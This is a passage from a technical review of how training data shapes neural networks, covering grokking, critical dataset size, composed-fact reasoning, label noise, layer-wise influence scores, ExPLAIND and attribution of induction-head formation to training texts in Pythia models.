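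Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit must store something for each example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A general circuit already answers any added example, so the norm it needs stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing needs 0.01 units of norm per example and the general circuit needs 20 units regardless. With 1,000 examples, memorizing needs 10 units, less than the general circuit. With 3,000, it needs 30 units, which is more. The two are equal when $0.01D = 20$, at $D = 2{,}000$ examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical dataset size doesn't change. Stronger weight decay should therefore make grokking faster without changing how much data it requires.

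A test of the claim about parameter norm used some networks trained on random labels, which leave nothing to learn but the individual examples. As the dataset grew, those networks needed more norm to produce the same logit. Networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit did not, though the norm needed varied a lot between random seeds.

Varma and colleagues tested the effect of removing data from a network that had already grokked. They trained it on all 12,769 questions, then continued training on a small subset. Every remaining example still followed the rule, and the network already contained a circuit that answered all the questions. But below a certain subset size, accuracy on the left-out questions fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted,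 and most of the other arithmetic and group-theory tasks they tried gave similar results.

An influence function probably could not have predicted ungrokking, because it describes small movements around one solution, and here the network moves to a different one. Looking for the examples responsible would not make sense either, since the subsets were random and only their size mattered.

There is less evidence for partial generalization. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy, which the theory allows but doesn't require. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 clearly ended in this state, one of them with 83% accuracy on unseen questions. Many others generalized only partially for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

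The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach 70%. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

### Composed facts and wrong labels

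Dataset size is a crude measure, and Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that it is the wrong one. They trained transformers to combine atomic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", into inferred facts, such as "Barack's wife is born in 1964". The training data contained all the atomic facts of an invented world and some of the inferred ones. They then tested the models on inferred facts that were not in the training data.

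With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its test accuracy had not yet exceeded 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more people and places to the dataset at a fixed ratio did not change the gap between fitting and generalizing.

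Counting what each solution must store explains both results. Let there be $N$ atomic facts and $\phi N$ inferred facts in the training data. A memorizing circuit stores all of them, $(1+\phi)N$. The general circuit looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so it stores each atomic fact at most twice. Memorizing therefore takes at least

$$\frac{(1+\phi)N}{2N} = \frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

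times as much storage, which is 5 times at $\phi = 9$ and 9.5 times at $\phi = 18$. The size $N$ cancels. In modular addition it wouldn't, because there the rule needs no stored facts and its cost stays fixed as examples are added. Wang and colleagues present their result as a correction to accounts based on dataset size, but the two fit together under the same efficiency argument.

Wang and colleagues also patched activations at successive checkpoints to see what changed inside the model. The middle layers already represented "Michelle" when grokking began. The effect of that representation on the answer then grew as the upper layers acquired the second lookup. This explains why the model could not combine some facts even after 2 million training steps. The training data included these facts, 5% of the atomic facts, but no inferred fact that relied on them. Training therefore never required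 the upper layers to look them up, so those layers never stored them. The model could use a fact in the second lookup only if it had trained on inferred facts that used it there.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the idea to real-world questions that require several facts, and adds data to raise the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. It cites rough thresholds of 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for faster generalization, and notes that they depend on the architecture.

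Wrong labels test the efficiency argument differently, since no rule can fit them. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) trained a two-layer network on modular addition, using half of all pairs and replacing 35% of the training answers at random. Without regularization, the network memorized the wrong answers and still answered nearly all unseen questions correctly. With weight decay, it stopped fitting the wrong answers and gave the true sums for those questions instead, so training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy was 100%.

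The rule and the exceptions were in different neurons. Doshi and colleagues took the Fourier transform $\tilde U$ of each neuron's weights and computed

$$\text{IPR} = \left(\frac{\lVert \tilde U\rVert_4}{\lVert \tilde U\rVert_2}\right)^4,$$

which is 1 if the weights contain a single frequency and close to 0 if they are spread evenly over many. Pruning the neurons with the lowest values first made the network forget the wrong answers but left test accuracy high. Pruning from the other end did the reverse. Weight decay turned nearly all the neurons into periodic ones, as one would expect if each false label costs extra norm and the rule covers the rest for free. With very high corruption or very little data, the network only memorized.

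### Bursts, rare classes and sentence structure

Data can also push a model towards a rule for finding the answer in its input. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave transformers eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth to label. A model can solve this by remembering each character's label from training, or by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label. They tested for copying with new characters given arbitrary labels, and for memory with familiar characters that had no match in the sequence.

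Natural language is bursty, meaning a rare word tends to recur soon after it appears. Chan and colleagues imitated this with sequences in which the ninth character's class had already appeared three times. The more such sequences the training data contained, the better the models copied and the worse they remembered. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, also improved copying and weakened memory. Copying emerged only when the data had both bursty sequences and many rare classes. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to copy on this data, so the architecture also matters.

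These models did one or the other, but large language models do both. The difference may come from how unevenly classes appear in the training data. Chan and colleagues made the class of rank $r$ appear with probability proportional to $r^{-s}$. At $s = 0$, all classes are equally common, and the models only copied. At $s$ near 1, where the most common class appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, the models memorized the common classes and copied for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages have roughly this skew.

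Sometimes the choice is between two rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), transformers learned to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which requires finding the main verb. A shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb would get this question wrong, but it works for every question in the training set. All the models therefore scored 100% on test questions like those in training, whichever rule they had learned.

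A second task mixed into training, in which the model repeats a statement, determined which rule it learned. None of the 50 random seeds led to the correct rule when no statement had a clause between its subject and verb, but most did when every statement had one. This is a problem for tracing a behaviour to similar training examples, because the decisive sentences contained no questions.

The number of different sentence structures separately affected whether the models memorized or generalized. When the repeated statements had fewer than 5 structures, the models memorized them and applied the correct rule only to those. With 50 or more, they settled on a general rule. Between 5 and 20, accuracy on the telling questions fluctuated during training and varied between seeds. In data dominated by simple statements, more variety made the models settle on the shortcut instead of the correct rule.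 Direct evidence for the shortcut has an even stronger effect. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), adding 10,000 questions that fit only the shortcut to 100,000 ambiguous ones reduced use of the correct rule to 0%.

### Is the data the main cause?

Several researchers emphasize the training procedure more. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) conclude that weight decay is the dominant control on grokking. On addition modulo 97, one of their networks did not generalize within 400,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.00001. At 0.0001, it generalized about 220,000 steps after fitting the training data, and at 0.001, about 25,000 steps after. At 0.002, it could not fit the training data. They also found that networks of the same width grokked at similar parameter sizes, although that comparison used only one run per configuration.

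These effects are large, but Manir and Rupa used the same 20% of the data throughout, so they can't show that weight decay matters more than the amount of data. They also note that larger fractions remove the delay. Ungrokking is more informative here because Varma and colleagues varied both. Whether the rule survived depended on the amount of data and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. Most of the disagreement goes away if weight decay mainly affects how fast the model learns the rule, since an experimenter who stops at 400,000 steps won't see a rule that takes a million to learn.

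The efficiency account doesn't by itself explain why grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Doshi and colleagues saw this even when many labels were wrong. Varma and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that gradient descent itself favors small-norm solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does.

Initialization matters too. Varma and colleagues cite work that produced grokking on ordinary tasks by starting with very large parameters, which weight decay then had to shrink a long way. In five runs by Manir and Rupa that differed only in random seed, four networks generalized after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth never did. The training procedure can also change the form of the rule. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the hyperparameters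 (settings such as the learning rate) led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

Model size interacts with data in a way that Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe as a race. They measured how long transformers take to memorize random labels and how long they take to generalize on modular division. Memorization time depended on the fraction $f$ of the model's storage capacity that the dataset would fill:

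$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{bits in the labels}}{0.785 \times \text{number of parameters}}.$$

A dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Small models therefore memorize slowly and can learn the rule first, without delayed generalization, even when they have room to store every example. Over ten datasets, the model size at which memorizing and learning the rule take equally long had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking became consistent, although the latter was typically about a third smaller. Song and Ye also predicted that for moduli above roughly 168, no model size would grok on every seed. Some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

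### Language-model pretraining

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. In pretraining, a model sees most text only once or a few times, so there is no long period in which it has fitted everything and still fails to generalize. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for grokking in a large model. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the 2025 paper defines grokking by training loss alone and tests the model only after fine-tuning, which could itself have produced the changes.

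Their own approach is to sort test items by whether the training text contained them. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They counted an item as exposed if the training text contained its key phrase, in either version, word for word. In five of six sets of items, the main model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on exposed items than on the others. Random divisions of the same items rarely produced such lags. Over the same period, a few attention heads began to attend more from the verb to the word that determines its form, with different heads for different constructions.

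The pattern is consistent with models learning particular phrases before the grammatical rule, but word frequency could explain it more simply. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to consist of common words, and a model learns common words early whether or not it has seen the phrase. Random divisions don't control for this. Also, a phrase counted as exposed if it occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps, so some may have appeared only after the model was already accurate. Adding or removing phrases and retraining would separate the two explanations, but Muckatira and colleagues didn't do this. Their models were small enough to train on a single graphics card, so the experiment would take little compute.

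## In which layers does a training example act?

The grokking experiments changed whole datasets. To connect a single training example with a part of the network, researchers can split its influence score into contributions from individual layers. A large contribution from the middle layers would suggest that the example mainly changed what those layers compute. The split is simple, but each layer's share also depends on how the network's parameters are scaled and how the method treats curvature, so the shares need careful interpretation.

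### Splitting an influence score

An influence score multiplies the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. Both gradients have one entry per parameter, so they can be split by layer, but the inverse Hessian generally can't. If changing a parameter in layer 3 alters the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter in layer 7, the Hessian has a nonzero entry for that pair. Its inverse can then combine the training gradient in layer 3 with the query gradient in layer 7, and the resulting term belongs to neither layer alone.

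EK-FAC ignores these cross-layer entries. Inverting the block-diagonal matrix that remains only means inverting each layer's block $G_l$ separately. The influence therefore becomes a sum:

$$I(z) \approx -\sum_l \nabla_l f^\top (G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1}\, \nabla_l \ell(z),$$

where $\nabla_l$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $l$, and $\lambda_l$ is the damping constant. Each term has a concrete meaning. It estimates the influence the example would have if only layer $l$ could change and all other parameters stayed frozen.

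Grosse and colleagues used this sum in 2023 to see where influence arises in their largest model. On average, all layers contributed about equally, but the distribution varied by query. Most of the influence came from the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, such as Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, and from the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. Influence for role-playing queries also came mainly from the middle layers, with some from layers at both ends of the network. The pattern was similar but less consistent in the 810-million-parameter model.

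They also took the 10,000 most influential passages for a query and reranked them using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. When the query was "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index", the top passage for the lower or upper third contained the name of the index. For the middle third, the top passage discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without naming the index. The middle layers seem to respond to related subject matter, and the lower and upper layers to shared words.

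Because the calculation left out the attention weights, a passage that mainly trained an attention head to copy would get a low score. The ranking by thirds included only passages that scored highly over all layers, so it could miss a passage that matters in only one third. The evidence for abstractness comes from reading the top passages. A more direct test would be to train only one group of layers on those passages and measure the effect on the query.

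The same calculation can divide influence among the tokens of a passage, because the training gradient is a sum over tokens. Token shares are harder to interpret, however, because the gradient at one token depends on earlier tokens through the activations and on later tokens through their losses. Removing the token with the largest share therefore may not have the largest effect.

### The problem of scale

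A network with two parameters shows how misleading layer shares can be. Let $f(x) = abx$, where $a$ is the first layer and $b$ is the second. The loss is half the squared error, the input is $x = 1$, the training target is 3 and the query target is 2.

Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. The output is 1, so the error is $-2$ on the training example and $-1$ on the query. The output changes at rate $b$ when $a$ changes, and at rate $a$ when $b$ changes. This gives

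$$\nabla \ell_{\text{train}} = (-1, -4), \qquad \nabla \ell_{\text{query}} = (-0.5, -2).$$

If we use the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, the influence is minus the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. The products are 0.5 for $a$ and 8 for $b$, so the second layer seems to account for 94% of the influence. If we instead set $a = b = 1$, the network computes the same function, but both products are 2, so each layer seems to account for half.

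The difference disappears if we divide each product by the parameter's own curvature. For this loss, the curvature is the square of the rate at which the output changes with the parameter. For $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, this gives $0.5/0.25 = 2$ and $8/4 = 2$, the same as for $a = b = 1$. Damping can bring part of the problem back:

| Divide each product by | $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ | $a = b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
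| 1 (identity matrix) | 0.5 and 8 | 2 and 2 |
| the parameter's own curvature | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| its own curvature plus 1 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 |

Grosse and colleagues avoid this by setting each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's mean curvature.

So a layer's share of a plain gradient product may reflect only how the network divides its scale between layers. Transformers allow similar rescalings. For example, doubling the matrix with which an attention head reads content and halving the one with which it writes the result leaves the model's output unchanged.

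Leaving out the cross-layer curvature also doubles the total in this example. The two corrected products add up to 4, but the total is only 2 (with negligible damping) if the matrix includes the interaction between $a$ and $b$. The block-diagonal sum counts the same correction twice, because either parameter could make all of it while the other stayed frozen. The 2 can't be divided uniquely between the parameters, since they produce the output only together.

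In real models, the choice of curvature matrix can change the layer scores substantially. *LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scored every layer of a language model on five datasets, both with a curvature correction (DataInf) and without one (TracIn), and used each method's scores to divide a fixed number of extra modules among the layers. The rank correlation between the two allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44. This low agreement means that at least one of the methods scores the layers poorly, but it doesn't prove that DataInf is right.

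### First, middle or last layers?

Calculating gradients for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only some layers. Much early work on influence functions used only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued that the first layer, which contains the word embeddings, was better. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute this in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* and favour the middle attention layers.

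The argument for the first layer concerns TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. TracIn scores an example by the product of its gradient with the query gradient, added up over several checkpoints. Suppose one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4. Training moves the weight by only 1, but both examples can still get large scores through it. Yeh and colleagues called this cancellation and measured it for a set of weights $W$ as

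$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_z |\nabla_W \ell(z)|}{|\Delta W|},$$

which is 9 in this case and 1 if all examples push the same way. They argued that weights with high cancellation make it harder to tell examples apart, and that embeddings have the least of it.

Vitel and Chhabra confirm that embeddings have low cancellation. In Mistral 7B, the average $C$ is 3.5 for the embeddings and between 15 and 21 for the other layer groups. But they show that high cancellation can be useful. If a mislabelled example pushes a weight up and a correctly labelled one pushes it down, the weight hardly changes but still separates the two examples well. They prove that adding such a weight can widen the gap between the two examples' scores.

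To compare layers in practice, they added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models on them. They then used a given group of layers to rank the training examples, removed the 30% ranked most harmful, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated this with ten random seeds for each configuration. Across the models and scoring methods, the correlation between cancellation and final accuracy was between −0.4 and 0.3.

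The results for particular layers are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. On Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, DataInf scores from layers 8 to 15 did best, winning 71% of their comparisons with other configurations. Scores from layers 0 to 7 won 69%. The second quarter of the layers also did best on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On RoBERTa-Large, however, the best scores came from the last six of its 24 layers, although TracIn did best with the embeddings. On Llama-3.2 1B, no group of layers did better than removing examples at random.

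How one combines scores also matters. Averaging over layers and validation examples lets a few very large scores dominate and lets scores with opposite signs cancel. Vitel and Chhabra tried voting instead. Each layer and each correctly predicted validation example gives $k$ votes to the training example it ranks as most harmful, $k-1$ to the next, and so on. On Mistral, voting moved the final classification layer's TracIn scores from twelfth place to joint first. Averaging had obscured useful information in the layer that had looked least informative.

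Retraining for every combination takes a lot of compute, so they propose using the noise detection rate instead, which is the share of the wrong labels that fall among the removed examples. Its correlation with final accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 with averaged scores, and with voting it reached 0.8 to 0.9 for most methods on Mistral. The area under the curve, which measures how strongly the wrong labels concentrate at the harmful end of the whole ranking, gave similar results. Both measures require knowing which labels are wrong, so they suit experiments with artificial noise. A high detection rate also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since on Llama some methods removed many wrong labels and still did no better than chance in final accuracy.

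The two studies measured different things, so their findings about the middle layers don't necessarily agree. Grosse and colleagues looked for passages that taught a pretrained model something, and used its MLP weights. Vitel and Chhabra looked for bad labels in fine-tuning data, and mostly used small matrices added to the attention layers for fine-tuning. The layers that work best for finding such passages may not work best for finding bad labels.

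### Uses of layer scores

Askari and colleagues use layer scores to decide where a model needs more capacity. For each layer, they add up the positive influence scores of all training examples on a validation set, and they take a large total as a sign that the layer is undertrained. In one application, they distributed 160 small trainable modules across the layers of Mistral 7B. Average accuracy on five tasks was 82.3% with their best variant and 81.0% with the best competing allocation.

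In the other application, they used the scores to decide how much to remove from each layer when cutting half of the model's weights. With a pruning method called SparseGPT, accuracy was 60.6%, a relative gain of 0.9% over the better of two other methods that remove different shares from different layers. But removing the same share from every layer gave 60.5%, so the practical benefit is very small. The interpretation is also uncertain, because the paper describes examples with positive scores as harmful in one place and helpful in another.

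*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses layer scores in activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs to strengthen or suppress a concept. The usual approach collects activations from texts with and without the concept and learns a map from one set to the other. It weights all texts equally, including those that express the concept weakly. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to texts with high influence on the concept, and calculate separate weights for each layer.

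Their query compares two completions of the same prompt, such as "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". They take the difference in average log-probability per token and average its gradient over many such pairs, which tends to cancel the influence of particular words. Within each layer, they then standardize the scores and convert them into weights that add up to 1. These weights depend only on how texts compare within a layer, which mostly removes the scaling problem between layers.

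The clearest gains were in suppressing toxic language. Dixon and colleagues tested the weighting with LinEAS, an existing method that learns the maps for all layers together. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of outputs judged toxic fell from 34% without steering to 9.5% with ordinary LinEAS and 1.8% with the weighted version. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 52% for both versions. The weighting did more damage when combined with a simpler method that fits each layer separately. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced toxicity from 26% to 18%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 52% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they used the same combination to make Llama write about particular objects, it succeeded in 3% of outputs, compared with 25% for the unweighted method.

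Influence on toxicity was strongest in the middle layers, but influence on objects and truthfulness was nearly uniform across layers. These scores cover only the MLP layers, as in the work by Grosse and colleagues. They estimate what would happen if the texts were added to training, not where the model learned a concept, because the texts come from separate datasets that may not have been in its training data. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.32 with a ranking based on activation similarity, which takes less compute, so the two methods select different texts. But Dixon and colleagues did not steer with the activation-similarity ranking, so any sensible weighting might produce some of the gain.

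### Following a training run step by step

All the scores so far describe a small change around a trained model. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the changes that took place during one actual training run. It extends path kernels, which express a trained network's prediction as a sum of comparisons between gradients along the path of training. Bell and colleagues derived an exact version in 2023, but it did not cover common features of modern training, such as small batches and weight decay.

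The method starts with a single training step, which moves the parameters from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. The change in the prediction for an input $x$ is exactly

$$f_{s+1}(x) - f_s(x) = \bar g_s(x) \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s),$$

where $\bar g_s(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction, averaged along the straight line between the two parameter settings.

The two-parameter network shows why the average is necessary. Starting from $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to 2.1 and 0.9, and the output rises from 1 to 1.89. During this step, $a$ averages 2.05 and $b$ averages 0.7. The first layer therefore contributes $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ and the second $0.4 \times 2.05 = 0.82$, for a total of 0.89. Using only the gradient at the starting point would give 0.85. The two layers still contribute unequally, but here the inequality reflects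 the actual training step, in which gradient descent moved $b$ four times as far as $a$.

The next task is to divide the movement of the parameters among the training examples. Eichin and colleagues do this for AdamW, the optimizer behind many language models. AdamW follows a running average of recent gradients, divides each entry by a measure of that parameter's recent gradient size, and applies weight decay. Each gradient is a sum over the examples in its batch, so the running average is too. If $u_{s,k}$ is the part of step $s$ that comes from example $k$, including what remains of its gradients from earlier steps, the final prediction is

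$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_s \sum_k \sum_i \bar g_{s,i}(x)\, u_{s,k,i} - \sum_s \sum_i \bar g_{s,i}(x)\, \eta_s w\, \theta_{s,i}.$$

Here $i$ runs over parameters, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the strength of weight decay. The last sum is the total effect of weight decay.

Each product $\bar g_{s,i}(x)\,u_{s,k,i}$ is one entry in a tensor indexed by training step, example and parameter. If the network has several outputs, the tensor has a further index for them. Summing all entries for a layer or an example gives its contribution. One can also restrict the sum along several indices at once, for example to measure how much one class of images affected a prediction through one layer during the first hundred steps. The full tensor is usually too large to store, so one has to choose the sums in advance.

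Eichin and colleagues first checked whether the contributions add up to the model's real predictions. When they approximated each average gradient with 100 points, the sums reproduced every classification of two image models and a small transformer. With 10 points, the sums reproduced only 75% of the transformer's classifications. This confirms the calculation, but many other ways of dividing a prediction would also add up correctly. A pruning test evaluated the scores more directly. They removed between 70% and 99% of an image classifier's parameters, keeping only the highest-scoring ones and the output layer. The pruned model's accuracy was comparable to that of a model pruned with an established method that retrains during pruning, and its outputs stayed closer to the original model's.

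The scores for training examples did less well. On photographs of cats and dogs, their linear datamodeling score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK (which approximates the network by a linear model). On handwritten digits, they performed about as well as TracIn and somewhat worse than TRAK, except in the test that left out a single example.

An exact account of a training run can still predict poorly what happens when the model is retrained without a given example, because removing the example changes all later parameters and therefore the other examples' gradients. The formula also treats AdamW's measure of gradient size as fixed, although every example contributes to it. Eichin and colleagues say the method is not designed to give causal explanations. They add that the datamodeling score concerns the average training run, whereas their scores describe a specific one.

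### What the method found in two models

The first case study is a one-layer transformer that groks addition modulo 113. It fitted its training data by about step 800 and answered all test questions correctly at step 1,939. While the model was memorizing, most of the influence came from the decoder, the last layer, which turns activations into scores for the possible answers. The attention and MLP layers then became more influential, and after them the decoder did again. Towards the end, weight decay had more influence than the training examples, and the embeddings' influence kept rising slightly while the other layers' influence fell.

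Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers learn a general way of representing the sums, and that the embeddings and the decoder then adjust to it. This adds detail to the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described, in which the memorized answers fade.

To test this, they took the attention layer and the first MLP matrix from the finished model, put them into a new network with otherwise random parameters, and trained it. The new network generalized within the first 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase. Transplanting only the attention layer had the same effect. Layers from an earlier checkpoint, at step 1,539, also worked, with slightly lower final accuracy. They also put the finished model's embeddings, second MLP matrix and decoder into unfinished checkpoints, which raised accuracy by more than 15%. Other combinations lowered accuracy.

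These interventions are good evidence for the layers' roles, but they don't test the scores of individual training examples, since the training data stayed the same. The scores show a pattern consistent with the general solution. After the memorization phase, a training question's influence on a test question through the decoder began to vary periodically with the difference between their answers. Retraining without the questions that have high influence under this pattern would show whether they matter.

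The second case study is EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Eichin and colleagues could not follow every training step because only 37 checkpoints from the first phase of training were available. At each checkpoint, they simulated one update on a new batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages and divided the resulting change in loss on other text into parts. The parts added up to the simulated change with an average error of less than 0.01%.

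Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the MLP layers, at first near the input and later near the output. After that, the attention layers contributed more, and influence shifted back towards the middle and lower layers. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations of its input and later learns to combine information from context, but they did not test this by intervention. To save computation, they also added up the gradients of all texts in each batch, so their result shows when influence shifted between layers but can't identify which training texts were behind the shift.

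## Which training examples build an attention head?

Influence is easier to trace to individual texts when the target is small. Mechanistic Data Attribution (Chen et al., ICML 2026) ranks training texts by their influence on a single attention head. Its main experiments cover the induction head and the previous-token head, which together form the copying circuit. The previous-token head is in an earlier layer and records which token came before each one.

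### From a head to a ranking of texts

Chen and colleagues look for induction heads as Olsson and colleagues did, by giving the model a repeated string of random tokens and measuring each head's prefix-matching score. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token right after the previous occurrence of the current token. It starts near 0.1 and rises to 0.4 or 0.5 while an induction head forms. The published Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to follow this rise, so Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest models and saved them more often.

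The next step is to select the head's own parameters. A head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. The method uses all four for induction heads but only the query and key matrices for previous-token heads, because the function of previous-token heads is mainly to attend to the right place.

The query in the influence formula is then a probe of what the head does, in place of a loss. For an induction head, the probe uses $M$ sequences of repeated random tokens:

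$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t r_t^{(m)} \cdot u_{y_t}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the vector the head adds at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and $u_{y_t}$ is the direction that raises the logit of $y_t$. The probe therefore measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token to copy. For a previous-token head, the probe is the head's average attention to the preceding token.

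The rest is the usual influence formula, with the gradients and the Hessian restricted to the head's parameters, $\theta_h$. Because $f$ measures an ability rather than a loss, a positive score means that the text strengthens the head. Chen and colleagues approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, except that they treat the query and key matrices as one block. The model multiplies queries by keys, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other, as with $a$ and $b$ in the two-parameter network $abx$. The value and output matrices get a block each, and the three blocks' scores add up to the total.

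### Deleting and duplicating the top texts

They scored every text in the period when the head forms, then trained again with the top texts deleted (by blocking their gradients) or duplicated. Each text is a training sequence of about 2,000 tokens. The numbers for induction heads were:

| Model | Training steps covered | Texts scored | Deleted | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
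| Pythia 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The paper gives the share of changed texts as at most 10%, though the duplicated texts for the largest model come to 12%.

Deletion delayed the head's formation and duplication generally sped it up, compared with control runs that changed the same number of random texts. This held in all four models and for both kinds of head. Chen and colleagues show the effects as curves, without a table of effect sizes. The changes were moderate. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head lost 0.26, but other heads grew stronger at the same time, which partly compensated for the loss.

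An attention pattern doesn't prove that a head does anything useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B at step 512, the previous-token heads already had a strong attention pattern, yet removing them did not harm the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues checked for this problem in induction heads by removing the head and measuring how far the logit of the correct copy fell. This measure ranked the deletion, duplication and control runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score. Their results for previous-token heads are weaker evidence because both the score and the probe measure only attention.

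Deletion and duplication also may not work this well elsewhere. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, tried them on fine-tuning data for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting or upweighting 2.5% of the data had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while replacing the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour reliably. These findings don't contradict the Pythia results, because fine-tuning for a behaviour differs in many ways from pretraining a head.

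### What the influential texts have in common

The XML, LaTeX and junk at the top of the ranking are all highly repetitive. One XML file stores colour settings for a computer terminal, and the long block of encoded data for each colour begins with the same characters. An induction head can use the first block to predict much of the second.

Influence is spread over many texts, but unevenly. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top tenth of the texts had about half of the total positive influence, so the average text in that group had about nine times as much as the average text outside it.

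The same texts tend to matter for different induction heads. Chen and colleagues took the 100,000 top texts for one head and scored them for every other head. Scores were high for the other induction heads and roughly ten times lower for most of the rest, so the texts are not just hard ones that influence everything. Deleting or duplicating these texts also changed the other induction heads. The ranking thus seems to pick out data for copying in general rather than for one particular head.

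An appendix to the paper partly tests whether a simple search for repeated phrases would do as well. Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same two-token and three-token phrases as the top texts, and with matching subject areas and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). Duplicating the control set strengthened the induction head less than duplicating the top texts did. A version of the method that scored only the head's attention, not its output, also did worse.

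The ranking still needs to be compared with two others. The first would rank the texts in the corpus by how repetitive they are, which a compression program could measure. Matching the phrases does not replace this comparison. The second would use ordinary influence functions on the whole model, with the loss on repeated text as the query. Without the second comparison, we can't tell how much restricting the calculation to one head helps.

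### Which repetitions matter?

Varying the statistics of the training text is a more direct way to learn what data an induction head needs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied two statistics in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Frequency is how often the text returns to a token A after an earlier "A B". Reliability is how often B then follows again. They generated text from the bigram statistics of web pages, set frequency and reliability to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 two-layer transformers on this text.

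Both quantities had to be high enough. The fitted boundary, where the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

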